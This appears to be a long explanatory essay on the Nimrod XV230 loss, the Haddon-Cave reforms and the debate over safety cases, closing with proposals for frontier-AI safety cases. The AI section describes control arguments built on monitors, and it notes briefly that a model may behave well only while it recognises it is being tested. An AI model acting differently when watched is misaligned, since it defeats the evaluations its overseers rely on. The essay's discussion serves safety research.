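The review found that cuts had weakened the Ministry of Defence's (MOD) airworthiness regime, partly by removing the posts and audits described earlier. Haddon-Cave recommended a single military regulator for all three services. The MOD promised in *MOD announces new Air Safety Authorty* (2009) that the new body would include independent air safety auditors. The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) opened on 1 April 2010 under Air Marshal Anderson, a three-star officer, with a two-star director for operations and another for technical matters. Its head reports to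 the MOD's most senior civil servant, outside the chain of command that operates the aircraft.

The MAA writes the rules on air safety, audits the people who must follow them and can order immediate action on an unsafe aircraft. Engineers in airworthiness posts can contact it without going through their superiors. Under this arrangement, an engineer at the Nimrod IPT who doubted the "Tolerable" grade for H73 could have raised it with the MAA, even if Baber was too busy to listen.

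In 2012 an outside panel, the MAA External Audit Panel, checked the MOD's progress. *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* lists the government's original response to each recommendation alongside the state of the work about two years later, and is mostly favourable to the new regulator. Commanders told the panel that they understood the MAA's role and independence, and that the rules had become shorter and easier to find, although the first wave of new rules had created a great deal of work.

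The MAA's funding and location made it less independent than Haddon-Cave had proposed. He wanted its money and staff protected from cuts, but the government funded it through the MOD's ordinary planning process, and the panel found that it had never reached its full number of staff. He also wanted it on a site entirely separate from the organisations that buy and operate aircraft, but most of its staff went to Abbey Wood in Bristol, where Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), the MOD's procurement and support organisation, also has offices. The shared budget matters more than the shared site, because the MAA had to compete for money in the same planning rounds as the teams it regulated.

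The MAA also took over responsibility for ordering inquiries into military air accidents. A joint team of investigators from the three services started work in 2011, with offices beside the civilian Air Accidents Investigation Branch at Farnborough. Each inquiry was to examine the wider causes of an accident as well as the technical ones. The regulator was therefore responsible for ordering inquiries that might criticise it. Haddon-Cave had recommended that any inquiry into the regulator's own conduct should report directly to the top of the ministry, and the government promised to put this in the MAA's charter. The panel found that by 2012 the arrangement existed but the charter did not mention it.

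### Duty holders

Before the crash, the IPT graded the Nimrod's hazards, but the crews at Kinloss who flew the aircraft did not know what it had decided. To remedy this, Haddon-Cave recommended duty holders at three levels, each a named person who answers for the risk to life from an aircraft. The MAA External Audit Panel found all three levels in place by 2012. The senior duty holder is the head of each service, the operating duty holder is in the command that flies the aircraft, and the delivery duty holder is at unit level, such as a station commander.

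Each duty holder takes advice from a chief air engineer and a senior operator, and a letter sets out the duty holder's authority. Haddon-Cave wanted these letters to treat airworthiness as a separate responsibility, whereas Baber's 2003 letter had left it to the last paragraph. The letters also had to make clear that an officer who delegates authority over airworthiness remains responsible for airworthiness.

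Under this system, an engineer who discovered that the Nimrod's duct stayed hot in flight would report it to the commander of the crews at risk. The commander could order them to switch off the cooling pack, accept the risk temporarily and record why, or refer the decision to a higher duty holder. In 2004, nobody who commanded the crews had to make that choice. This reform seems the most likely to have changed the outcome for XV230, because it required only a conversation about how the cooling pack worked, rather than better analysis.

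A chain of duty holders can also blur who is answerable. For civilian-operated aircraft on the military register, the MOD uses a single accountable manager instead. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Civil Aircraft Airworthiness Information and Procedures* (2022) contrasts this manager with the military system and notes that the manager cannot transfer the accountability. In *Ministers should always be ultimately accountable*, a comment for the Spectator on the government's response, Blackburn objected that responsibility appeared to stop with senior officers and never reach a minister. He also overstated the MAA's independence from the MOD, since it is part of the department and works under a charter from the Defence Secretary.

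### What "agreed in principle" meant

The Military Aviation Authority (2014) counted 84 recommendations, of which the government had accepted 62 in full and 18 in principle, and rejected four. Haddon-Cave praised the speed and thoroughness of the response. But the government substantially changed several of the 18 it accepted in principle, including the two most important recommendations on who should write and own the safety case.

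Haddon-Cave wanted the regulator to own every Risk Case, but the government gave ownership to the duty holders, with the Military Aviation Authority auditing them. This was probably an improvement, because a regulator cannot independently audit a safety case it owns, and ownership by duty holders is closer to Cullen's idea of an operator demonstrating safety to itself. The disadvantage is that commanders who need the aircraft for operations also own the document that might restrict its use.

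The MOD took charge of compiling safety cases but still relied on the manufacturer for the initial design safety case. A lecture advertised by HAW Hamburg (2025), a German university, suggests that this arrangement continues for the RAF's new extended-range Chinook helicopter. The speaker's team prepares the equipment part of the safety case so that the RAF's chief engineer can understand the risk and pass it to the person who will ultimately carry it. Manufacturers have design evidence that nobody else has, so excluding them would make little sense. The MOD still has to be an intelligent customer, and the MAA External Audit Panel did not establish whether it had become one.

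Some recommendations addressed specific failures in the Nimrod work. Haddon-Cave asked the MOD to reclaim the cost of the first two phases of the safety case from BAE Systems, and the government agreed in principle and passed the matter to its lawyers. He thought a team leader should not also be the project engineer, as Baber had been. By 2012 combining the posts was no longer the norm, but the panel found at least one team that still did so. He also asked the MOD to discourage the use of PowerPoint everywhere, and the government agreed that slides were unsuitable for considering complex issues in detail.

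The government rejected four recommendations outright. The most consequential concerned release to service, the formal permission for a type of aircraft to fly within stated limits. Haddon-Cave wanted the MAA to grant it, but the government thought his model too slow for operations and too weak in its controls. It left the power with the service chiefs' staffs and had the MAA check each release before it took effect. The government also declined to create a professional body for safety experts, since engineering institutions already had specialist groups. The other two rejected recommendations were to rename DE&S's directors of "change" as directors of "stability" and to adopt the name "Risk Case".

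### Why the MOD kept the name

The decision on the name still causes disagreement. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, argues that others in the field should not recommend risk cases because authorities such as the MOD have "reviewed and rejected" them. It adds that Haddon-Cave designed the Risk Case to replace the safety case, not to accompany it. The paper is right about the replacement, since he recommended both a new name and a new definition, but its argument against recommending risk cases is too broad.

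In 2009 the government rejected the recommendation to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", saying that people across defence and civil industry widely used and understood the existing term and that changing it would cause confusion. It promised to achieve the same intent without the new name. It accepted a single case for each aircraft throughout its life, a role for front-line staff, and Haddon-Cave's definition for use in military aviation. The government did not argue in its response that managing risk was the wrong purpose or that a Risk Case would work less well than a safety case, so the MOD's decision is weak evidence against Risk Cases.

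The MOD kept the old name, "safety case". In 2012 the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) told the outside panel that Defence Standard 00-56 would include the new definition when the MOD reissued it. The MOD has since reissued the standard more than once, including in 2017, but the MAA's current manual still takes the older definition from it, a structured argument that "a system is safe".

The older definition at least requires an argument and evidence. But it also keeps the wording that Haddon-Cave blamed for self-fulfilling documents, in which a team starts from the claim that its aircraft is safe. The term "safety case" is still in use. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026), which sets policy for all the department's activities, is titled "Risk Assessments and Safety Cases" and has separate sections on passing risks up the chain and on the risks of organisational change.

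### What happened to the safety cases

In 2012 the MAA External Audit Panel marked the recommendation for a single, concise safety case as complete because the regulations now required one. It did not examine in detail whether anyone had shortened the cases or made them consistent, so its check gave little information about the quality of the documents. Haddon-Cave had complained about audits that only checked whether a rule existed. The panel also found that maintainers and operators were taking a growing part in safety cases, but that some people were still unsure who owned a case as it passed from design to operation.

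The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) concedes in the introduction to its manual that all too often a safety case is "simply a repository for the Safety evidence", with nothing connecting the evidence to a claim. Equipment teams at DE&S had often run the safety case work, although the rule was that duty holders owned it. The MAA's auditors found a poor understanding of what makes a safety case robust, particularly while the MOD was buying an aircraft. Problems then emerged late, and the MOD had to restrict how crews could use the aircraft. This is among the strongest evidence that the reforms fell short, because a regulator has little reason to exaggerate faults that persisted under its own supervision.

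The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) commissioned a report from Niteworks, a partnership between the MOD, industry and academia. The report, delivered on 21 October 2016, almost seven years after the Haddon-Cave review, recommended that regulations clearly require a safety case built around an argument, set in the aircraft's operating context and kept up throughout its life. The case should cover more than equipment, including training, personnel and logistics. The report also recommended that safety influence the decision to buy an aircraft, and that the MAA endorse the case at key stages before putting the aircraft on the military register. The MAA accepted the recommendations and rewrote its rules and manual to match.

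Two later rules deal with faults that the Nimrod case had shown. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1207* requires commanders to have a strategy for using safety data, so that they can "routinely validate" the claims in the safety case. If the Nimrod IPT had done this, it would have had to compare the safety case's leak rate with the leaks that ground crews were recording. *MAA RI 2022 05* (2022) refers to a yearly check of the "Live" safety case by the operating duty holder, which addresses the complaint that safety cases sat untouched on shelves. Both rules address the right problems, but their value depends on the people who carry out the checks.

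Sixteen years after the review, the MOD's procurement arm, DE&S, still regarded unsound safety cases as a risk to the whole organisation. It had redefined one of its main corporate risks, as it explained in *SEB 048* (2023), a bulletin to its safety staff. The old risk, a failure of its whole safety management system, was too broad to assess or reduce any further, so the new one concerned the state of its safety cases. DE&S measured this with a Safety Case Maturity Tool, and its bulletin *Mandating the Use of the Updated Safety Case Maturity Tool (SCMT)* (2025) made a revised version compulsory for all platforms and large, complex systems. These bulletins concern more than aircraft and give no scores, so they do not show that aviation safety cases are bad.

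### The view from RAF Waddington

Interviews at RAF Waddington, a front-line base in Lincolnshire, give some idea of how the reforms worked for the people under them. An engineer with 24 years' service, doing research at Loughborough University, interviewed 30 people there by March 2011 and 21 in the spring of 2016. Four people took part both times. Most interviewees were sergeants or above, or had a direct safety role. The researcher also read internal safety documents, sat in on meetings and, in 2016, joined discussions with more than 100 staff during a visit to RAF Cranwell.

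The study is limited because its participants volunteered, nearly all the interviews took place at one base, and the researcher had helped carry out some of the changes under discussion. The interviews also recorded what people thought about safety, which may differ from how safe the work was. But as a colleague who knew the work, the researcher was probably more likely to hear frank complaints than an official auditor.

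Everyone interviewed knew about the crash and could name changes that followed from it. Most thought these had made the RAF safer, though few thought it was as safe as it should be. Staff across the RAF sent in more than 1,000 error reports in the year after the review, compared with 10 under the previous system in 2008, and the number then grew by about 10% a year. The increase is good evidence that people had become more willing to report mistakes, but it is not a reliable measure of how many they made. Some staff also suspected colleagues of filing reports to protect themselves.

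The complaints were mostly about people and paperwork. Station commanders now carried legal responsibility for the risks of flying but had little control over who filled the key safety posts under them. Many people qualified for these posts only after starting the job, and some were given the job because a medical or personal problem prevented them from deploying. They were then posted elsewhere. The Ministry of Defence says it keeps written safety cases partly because staff turnover is high and the documents preserve a record of past decisions. But new staff still need time and training to question that record, and many of the staff at Waddington were doing two or three jobs at once.

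Some felt the reforms had produced too much checking. One person thought staff spent so long on assurance paperwork that they had little time to look for what might go wrong. Others said that under pressure, people still put operational needs first and took short cuts. Haddon-Cave said in 2015 that the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) was on course to become a world-class regulator, but few at Waddington agreed.

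The finding closest to the Nimrod's failure was that the RAF documented safeguards as having reduced risks to an acceptable level without routinely testing whether they worked. Nobody had checked the Nimrod Safety Case's claim about fire suppression either.

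## Whether the fault lies in the safety case method

Haddon-Cave blamed the people who wrote and approved the Nimrod Safety Case, and wanted the MOD to keep the method. Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who specialises in system safety, thinks the method itself encourages such failures, because engineers have to argue for a conclusion they should be testing. Competent staff and a strong regulator can prevent a repeat if Haddon-Cave is right, but if Leveson is right, even competent staff will write misleading safety cases.

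The Nimrod safety case was prepared so poorly that it shows little about what the method can achieve when applied competently. But most of its faults had also appeared in other safety cases, and nobody has measured how often they occur or whether the alternatives do better.

### Kelly's seven traps

Tim Kelly of York, who helped to develop the modern safety case, published "Are Safety Cases Working?" in 2008, the year before the Nimrod Review. The article listed seven traps in using safety cases, and Haddon-Cave recommended the list to the nuclear industry in his 2017 speech.

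| Trap | What goes wrong | In the Nimrod work |
|---|---|---|
| Apologetic safety case | Developers explain away a flaw so that they do not have to consider a redesign. | The IPT let crews keep using the cooling pack after XV227's duct burst. |
| Document-centric view | The team aims to produce a document, not a compelling argument. | Chris Lowe of BAE Systems cared more about impressive-looking reports than their content. |
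| Approximation to the truth | The argument leaves out the rough edges. | BAE Systems presented the work as complete with 40% of hazards Open. |
| Prescriptive safety case | The work becomes routine, and a parade of detail takes the place of an argument. | Staff treated the project as paperwork for an aircraft that was "safe anyway". |
| Shelf-ware | Nobody consults the safety case once it is finished. | Very few people at Kinloss knew that it existed. |
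| Imbalance of skills | Someone can write the safety case, but nobody can challenge its assumptions. | QinetiQ's staff signed for reports they had not read. |
| Illusion of pictures | Complex, colourful diagrams make writers and readers overconfident. | No clear match. |

Kelly called the document-centric view "the biggest bear-trap". He did not count how many safety cases fell into each trap, so his list can't show that the method usually fails. But it weakens the defence of the method that the Nimrod team's mistakes were highly unusual, because Kelly, a leading advocate of the method, considered the same mistakes typical.

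### The apologetic case

An apologetic safety case has the form "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because...". Kelly thought developers wrote such cases when a system was already in production and redesigning it would be economically or politically unacceptable.

Suppose an engineer in 2004 had noticed that the Nimrod's hot duct ran close to fuel couplings. In an honest safety case, the engineer would have listed possible remedies, such as shielding the couplings or switching off the cooling pack in flight, and compared the cost of each with the risk it removed, as ALARP requires. In an apologetic safety case, the engineer would have started from the decision to leave the aircraft alone, then justified it by arguing that leaks were rare, that insulation covered the duct, and that no Nimrod had burned this way in 30 years.

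Some of those reasons could be true, and the conclusion could even be right. But the decision came first, so an engineer who found one reason to be false would look for another instead of reconsidering the design. A reviewer can test for this by asking what the team would have changed if a particular reason had been false.

The Nimrod fits this trap only in part. BAE Systems' analysts seem to have believed that the duct was cold for most of the flight and that the bay had fire suppression, so they would have seen no flaw to excuse. The IPT's conduct after the XV227 incident fits better, because the team knew that escaping air had ruined fuel seals. But the cost of a redesign does not explain why the pack stayed in use, since crews could fly without it, as they did immediately after the crash.

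### The illusion of pictures

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram format developed largely at York, sets out a safety argument as a tree. The main claim is at the top, supporting claims branch out below it, and each branch should end in evidence such as a test report.

For Hazard H73, an engineer could have written "The fire risk from the duct is acceptable" in the top box of the diagram. Boxes below it would have claimed that fuel leaks were improbable, that the duct was hot only during engine start, and that the zone had fire suppression. Each of these claims would have had a reference to leak records or design documents beneath it. The tree would have looked complete because every branch ended in evidence, even though the claims about the duct and the fire suppression were false. The diagram shows which evidence is supposed to support each claim, but a reader has to look inside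 the aircraft to learn whether the claim is true.

Habli and Kelly (2007), in *Safety Case Depictions vs. Safety Cases*, warned of an "illusion of truth" in safety case diagrams. They held that a safety case depends on the quality of its reasoning and the trustworthiness of its evidence, and that a notation such as GSN can only depict these.

Diagrams can also hide unfinished work. Kelly's example of an approximation to the truth was a single box claiming that "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated", with a reference to the hazard log. In the Nimrod safety case, that box would have covered all the Open hazards. If the engineers had drawn a branch for each hazard, two in five branches would have lacked finished evidence, and anyone at the handover meetings could have noticed.

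Drawing everything also has drawbacks. Haddon-Cave told the nuclear conference that he had seen GSN drawings yards long, and that there was "a false comfort in complexity". He also thought that GSN could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the top box states the conclusion before anyone has done the analysis. In *Safety Case Notations*, Holloway proposed five text-based formats for people who find diagrams harder to use. These might help such readers follow an argument, but they would not correct a false claim about fire suppression.

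### Ladbroke Grove

Lord Cullen, whose Piper Alpha report had brought safety cases to the offshore industry, found problems with them when he investigated the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. His findings began to appear in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod Safety Case started. Haddon-Cave used these findings in 2017 to show that his own criticisms were neither new nor confined to the military.

Cullen found that rail operators relied too much on outside experts to write their safety cases. Mr Brown, the railway inspector who had called this practice ineffective, also linked it to poor communication within the companies. He said managers had not involved everybody in the process or produced documents that staff found accessible, understandable and helpful. Some senior executives told Cullen that they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions were.

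The operators also wrote their safety cases mainly to satisfy the regulations, when they should have written working documents that improved safety controls. A company that does this can stop once it has written something under every required heading, even if nobody has learned anything about the railway. Audits seldom exposed this. Major Holden, the former inspector who complained that auditors chased paper trails, thought that some of them lacked the necessary skill and suspected that many saw their whole job as checking compliance with an already accepted safety case.

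The rail companies were civilian businesses, so military culture and the MOD's cuts cannot explain why they had the same faults as the Nimrod project. But Cullen was investigating an industry after a disaster, when failures were easier to find than successes. The same faults can also occur with checklists, which a company can pay a consultant to fill in and an auditor can approve without inspecting the track, so Cullen's findings are evidence against badly supervised paperwork in general.

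### Leveson's objection

Leveson argued in her lecture slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that regulators should not certify a system on the basis of an argument for its safety. Her premise was that engineers can always find an argument and evidence that a system is safe, whether or not it is. People also tend to look for evidence that supports the goal they have been given and to interpret it in that light, which is called confirmation bias. Engineers told to prove that a system is safe will therefore concentrate on the evidence that it is.

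The mistakes about H73 give her some support. The Military Aviation Authority listed five, and every one made a fire seem less likely or less dangerous. If careless mistakes were as likely to exaggerate danger as to understate it, all five would understate it only one time in 32. However, the authority was explaining how engineers had missed a hazard, so it had reason to list the mistakes that concealed it.

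Some of the bias also predated the safety case. People at all three organisations already trusted the Nimrod's flying record, and they would have brought the same belief to a different method. Leveson could fairly answer that a method for finding hazards should counteract complacency, and that asking people to show the aircraft was safe reinforced it.

Her alternative is to look for "scenarios leading to unsafe system behavior". In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the technique she advocates, engineers first model how the parts of a system, including its operators, control one another. They then state the constraints that must hold to prevent an accident and search for ways the system could violate them. For the Nimrod, one constraint would be that fuel must never touch a hot duct. An engineer might then ask where fuel could come from during refuelling and whether the cooling pack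 would be running at the time.

This approach suits the overflow well, because Leveson separates accidents in which a component fails from those in which working components interact badly. She reported that an STPA study of a missile defence system found so many ways it could launch by accident that testing and deployment stopped for six months. In many of these cases, every component was working as intended. In a joint project with the Japanese space agency on its unmanned cargo spacecraft, STPA also identified causes that a conventional fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, had missed. These are Leveson's accounts of her own technique. They compare ways of finding hazards, so they do not establish that banning safety cases would make systems safer.

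The Nimrod project also included a search for danger, the zonal hazard analysis, in which engineers recorded the fire risk from the duct as H73. STPA might have caught the overflow, but the project went wrong on H73 after engineers had logged it, when nobody established the facts and the IPT graded it Tolerable. After any such search, somebody has to decide which dangers are acceptable, and the same bias can enter then.

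Leveson overstated the Nimrod inquiry's conclusion when she wrote that the inquiry "placed primary responsibility for accident on use of safety cases". Haddon-Cave's 2017 speech lists seven factors behind the loss, and the outsourced safety case is the sixth, after poor design, a history of fuel leaks, heavier operational use, ageing and the MOD's reorganisation. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, which uses the Nimrod as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", comes closer to his view by calling safety cases a major contributor.

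Part of the dispute is over definitions. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) confined the term "safety case" to an argument for why a system is safe. Kelly and John McDermid wanted a case that argues that the risks are under control. Her objection applies less strongly to that kind of case, because a team writing one has a reason to list the hazards it has not finished dealing with, but the team can still set out to prove that the risks are under control.

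### A prescribed process

Regulators can tell companies which steps to follow instead of relying on a safety argument. In *NYTimes*, a discussion on an email list for system safety engineers, Leveson (2014) argued that a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because the company follows it without choosing which information to show the regulator.

Peter Ladkin, a professor at the University of Bielefeld, asked in the same discussion why, if the bias was such a big problem, certifiers in civil aerospace did not "suffer from it in spades". He meant the engineers whom the American regulator authorises to approve designs on its behalf. They follow prescribed procedures but depend on information from the manufacturers.

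The Nimrod project is weak evidence for prescriptive rules, because QinetiQ and the IPT already had rules to follow and ignored them. A rule requiring someone to inspect every compartment would have helped if an inspector had noted that the dry bay had no fire suppression. But an engineer would still have to judge whether a fuel leak was "improbable", and could prefer the comforting answer.

### The replies from defenders

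In 2017 Haddon-Cave still thought safety cases "invaluable", but he told the nuclear conference that people could use them as a "comfort blanket" to avoid facing real risks, and that in some fields they had become part of the problem. He thought the solution was to change how organisations wrote, owned and challenged them, and he based his recommendations to the MOD on that view.

*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* is the most detailed answer to Leveson. Peter Wilkinson worked for Britain's offshore safety regulator from 1991 to 2001 and then led the design of Australia's, so he was defending regimes he had helped to build. He accepted that confirmation bias was a problem, but said this was why British and Australian offshore regulators put so much emphasis on rigorously challenging each safety case. He thought Leveson had paid too little attention to this. He called the Nimrod "a seriously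 flawed safety case model", which is fair, since the aircraft had no regulator independent of the MOD to challenge the work.

Wilkinson also challenged Leveson's statement that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. He wrote that she had given no source and that the published North Sea figures did not support her. Those figures began only in the late 1990s, several years after the offshore regulations, so they cannot be used to compare before and after cleanly.

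Leveson had contrasted safety cases with the American nuclear submarine programme. Wilkinson replied that prescriptive rules work there because one organisation runs a few similar classes of boat, whereas oil platforms differ too much for one rulebook to cover them all. His point is reasonable for oil, but it weakens the argument for using a safety case on the Nimrod. The fleet had about 20 similar aircraft and a single operator, so by his reasoning detailed rules might have suited it well.

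The argument for the method is that it makes the reasoning visible. *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, a report published by NASA, covers a broader category that includes safety cases and arguments about other properties such as security. It notes that guidelines and standards essentially specify only what evidence to produce, whereas an assurance case also explains why the evidence supports the claim. The writer of an assurance case can adapt the argument to an unusual system or a new technique. A contributor to *Measurement + Control*, another discussion on the engineers' email list, thought that stating the reasons openly should help combat confirmation bias, because others can then question them.

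This benefit depends on reviewers who question them. Kelly wanted one person to develop a safety case and another, with different skills, to attack its assumptions. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues described such reviews as manual, often labour-intensive and dependent on expensive expertise. A regulator with little money will be tempted to check only that the document exists.

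The same contributor to *Measurement + Control* regretted that so many teams had written their arguments after the fact, which supported Leveson's position. The contributor also thought that the reply "But that's not proper use of safety cases" grew weaker each time it was used. If defenders classify every failure as misuse, no accident can count against the method. To avoid this, they would need to show that ordinary organisations, with ordinary budgets and deadlines, use it properly more often than they would an alternative.

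### Fallacies in real safety cases

A few researchers have examined safety cases directly. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues found eight publicly available safety arguments and selected three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. Two of the researchers independently reviewed each one for faulty reasoning, then compared notes and agreed on which passages were fallacious.

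| Safety case | Part reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller vertical gaps between aircraft in European airspace | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste store in Swiss clay | 22 pages of text | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| European airspace under a single air traffic organisation | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 14 |

The agreed totals add up to 45 fallacies, counting once any that both reviewers found. The most common error in the first safety case was evidence that did not support the claim above it. For example, four statements were meant to show that the design of pilots' training was valid, but three stated only that parts of the training had been specified. The third safety case treated each region of airspace separately and ignored what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. The Nimrod team made a similar mistake when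 it overlooked fuel that came from outside the dry bay.

The two reviewers agreed on only eight of the 45 fallacies. That understates their agreement, because reviewer A stopped marking one repeated error after its first few appearances. If he had marked the other 11 instances, they would have agreed on 19, still fewer than half. This disagreement matters for the defence that trained reviewers will catch bad arguments, since both men knew what a fallacy was and were looking only for fallacies.

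The two safety cases reviewed as GSN diagrams contained 43 of the 45 fallacies, and the one written as text contained two. This is weak evidence against diagrams, because both GSN cases were preliminary and the reviewers did not read the text around the diagrams, which may have contained some of the missing reasons. The researchers also did not compare these cases with systems certified in another way, and they judged the form of the arguments, not whether the airspace or the waste store was safe.

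Greenwell and colleagues drew on this work and five general catalogues of fallacies to compile a list of 33 for reviewers. They left out deliberate deception, which they assumed did not occur in safety arguments, and wishful thinking, which they thought unlikely to appear explicitly. Haddon-Cave found both deliberate concealment and a general belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" in the Nimrod work. The list would also have helped little with H73, whose main problem was false facts, because a reviewer could have approved the reasoning without learning that the facts were wrong.

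### Putting a number on confidence

Other researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence a safety argument deserves. An analyst typically scores each piece of evidence, then uses a formula to combine the scores up the argument tree to score the top claim. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 such techniques for NASA. They tried to reproduce each technique's published example, then looked for a similar case in which the same calculation gave an implausible result.

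Graydon and Holloway found such counterexamples for nine of the 12. Only two of the techniques had been assessed empirically, and the proponents of the others generally offered one worked example with a believable answer.

A formula such as simple averaging can mislead. In an invented example, an argument depends on ten equally weighted items of evidence, and an analyst scores nine at 0.95 and one, the claim about fire suppression, at zero because no such system exists. The average is 0.855, which looks reassuring even though the last defence against a fire is missing. An analyst could choose a stricter formula, but would need a way to know which formula to trust. Graydon and Holloway acknowledged that a technique with counterexamples might still do better on average than the alternatives. Controlled experiments or historical studies would have to show whether it does.

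### Whether safety cases work

NASA also sponsored research on the value of assurance cases in general. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described 12 examples of their use in various fields, and in 2017 the same three asked what it would mean for assurance cases to "work". They collected claims about the benefits, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and allocate responsibility better. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases*, pointed out that the 2017 results came entirely from published literature, little of it systematic, and from interviews with practitioners. Interviews can show what engineers find useful, but they are limited evidence that the method works, since an engineer at BAE Systems in 2004 might also have praised the Nimrod project.

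The evidence from the offshore industry has the same weakness. Wilkinson cited a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that safety case regulations had improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never had their operations examined so systematically before. Vectra also found mixed opinions about the effect on safety culture, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. The review covered the perceived benefits and disadvantages of the regime, so it could not establish how many accidents the regulations had prevented.

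In February 2021, Habli and two colleagues called the evidence for the value of safety cases "weak", meaning that nobody had yet assured comparable systems with and without safety cases and measured which were safer. All three work at York, where much of the method originated, so they had little reason to understate its success. They added that weak evidence does not show that safety cases are worthless, and that most other safety activities lack such evidence too.

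Accidents are too rare for a trial to show quickly whether safety cases reduce them. If safety cases halved the rate of aircraft losses, from two per million flying hours to one, a trial with ten million hours in each group would be expected to produce 20 losses without safety cases and ten with them. That would take 50 fleets in each group, each flying 10,000 hours a year for 20 years. Even then, if the two groups were equally safe, chance would divide 30 losses at least that unevenly about one time in ten.

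Habli and colleagues therefore suggested measuring effects that appear sooner, such as whether engineers better understand how software failures contribute to hazards. They sketched a study comparing a safety case, a detailed hazard log and the documents that an aviation software standard requires. The study would count software-related safety events over five years. They admitted it would be expensive and that companies were unlikely to pay to assure the same system twice.

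More recently, researchers have tried to make safety arguments easier to challenge. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) classified defeaters, the doubts or counter-evidence that could undermine a claim. Considering defeaters makes the search for danger that Leveson advised part of the safety case itself, but a classification cannot show that reviewers who use it will find more faults.

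Experiments on reviewers would be much cheaper than experiments on whole industries. Another contributor to *NYTimes* proposed testing whether an explicit argument helps or hinders a reviewer in finding weaknesses, and whether leading reviewers to expect a safe system changes what they notice. Using the Nimrod case, researchers could give two groups of engineers the same file on the dry bay, including the false claim about fire suppression, and tell only one group that the aircraft had flown safely for 30 years. They could then count how many engineers in each group asked to see the bay.

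## Safety cases proposed for frontier AI

Since 2024, researchers have proposed that frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, should write safety cases for their systems. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, argued that safety cases suit a fast-changing field because developers can choose the ways of assessing and reducing risk that fit each system. They also thought that writing the argument down would help expose its gaps. They acknowledged Leveson's criticism and the lack of evidence that safety cases work.

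By December 2026, safety cases had moved from research papers into company policy. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, says it now uses them. Google DeepMind's policy requires them for some models, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes reports that serve part of the same purpose. But at all three companies, the people who write the argument work for the company that decides whether it is good enough.

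### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments that a safety case could use into four types, which they called inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. Suppose the concern is that a model could help somebody break into a power company's computers. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model can't do this even without safeguards. In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards prevent it, such as denying the model internet access and using a monitor to stop suspicious actions. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could do it but claims that it will consistently behave well. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible.

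The evidence becomes harder to collect as models become more capable. A developer can test whether a model finds a flaw in software, but trustworthiness is harder to test because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. A developer who defers to an AI adviser must first show that the adviser deserves trust.

### What an AI safety case contains

Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, divided a safety case into four components. Three are the familiar argument, evidence and setting (which they call the scope). The fourth is the objectives, which state what "safe enough" means.

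They sketched each component for an imaginary chatbot that anyone with a free account could use and that had a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The objective was to keep the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument was that the system was not capable enough to cause serious harm, because it stayed below a set of "red lines", each marking a dangerous capability. The evidence included a report on how the developer had identified the risks, consultations with experts on where to put the red lines, test results, and a report from outside specialists who had tried to make the system misbehave.

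None of that evidence could establish the number in the objective. A clean operating record would have to last about 30 million years to support that number with 95% confidence, so it would be even less use than the Nimrod's. Buhl and colleagues offered the sketch only as an illustration. A companion paper, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), uses an objective without numbers, because a figure would suggest "a level of calculability and rigour that is currently not within reach". The lack of a number leaves more room to disagree about whether the developer has met the objective.

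AI safety cases also have an unusually wide scope. Long (2026), a doctoral student among the safety engineers at York, explained in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that engineers don't usually try to cover deliberate misuse. The developer of a public chatbot has to cover it, since some users may want help with a cyberattack.

The system also keeps changing after release, because users find better prompts and other companies build tools around it. Buhl and colleagues therefore included a margin in their sketch for a year of such improvements and some further training. Once the system used up that margin, the developer would have to write a new safety case.

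Many developers already had safety frameworks, which are company policies for assessing and limiting the risks of all their frontier models. Sixteen companies had promised to publish one by early 2025. A typical framework names dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and lists the safeguards that a model above the threshold needs. Buhl and colleagues distinguished frameworks from safety cases, which each concern one system. In a safety case, the developer must show that it followed its framework and explain why following it makes that system safe enough.

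### The cyber inability argument, step by step

Goemans and colleagues, several of whom worked at the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), wrote a template for arguing that a model can't significantly help cyberattackers. They used Claims Arguments Evidence, a simpler notation than GSN. It connects claims to evidence mainly through decomposition and substitution. Decomposition splits a claim into parts and works only if the parts cover the whole claim. Substitution replaces a claim about the real world with a claim about something testable, and works only if the two are similar enough.

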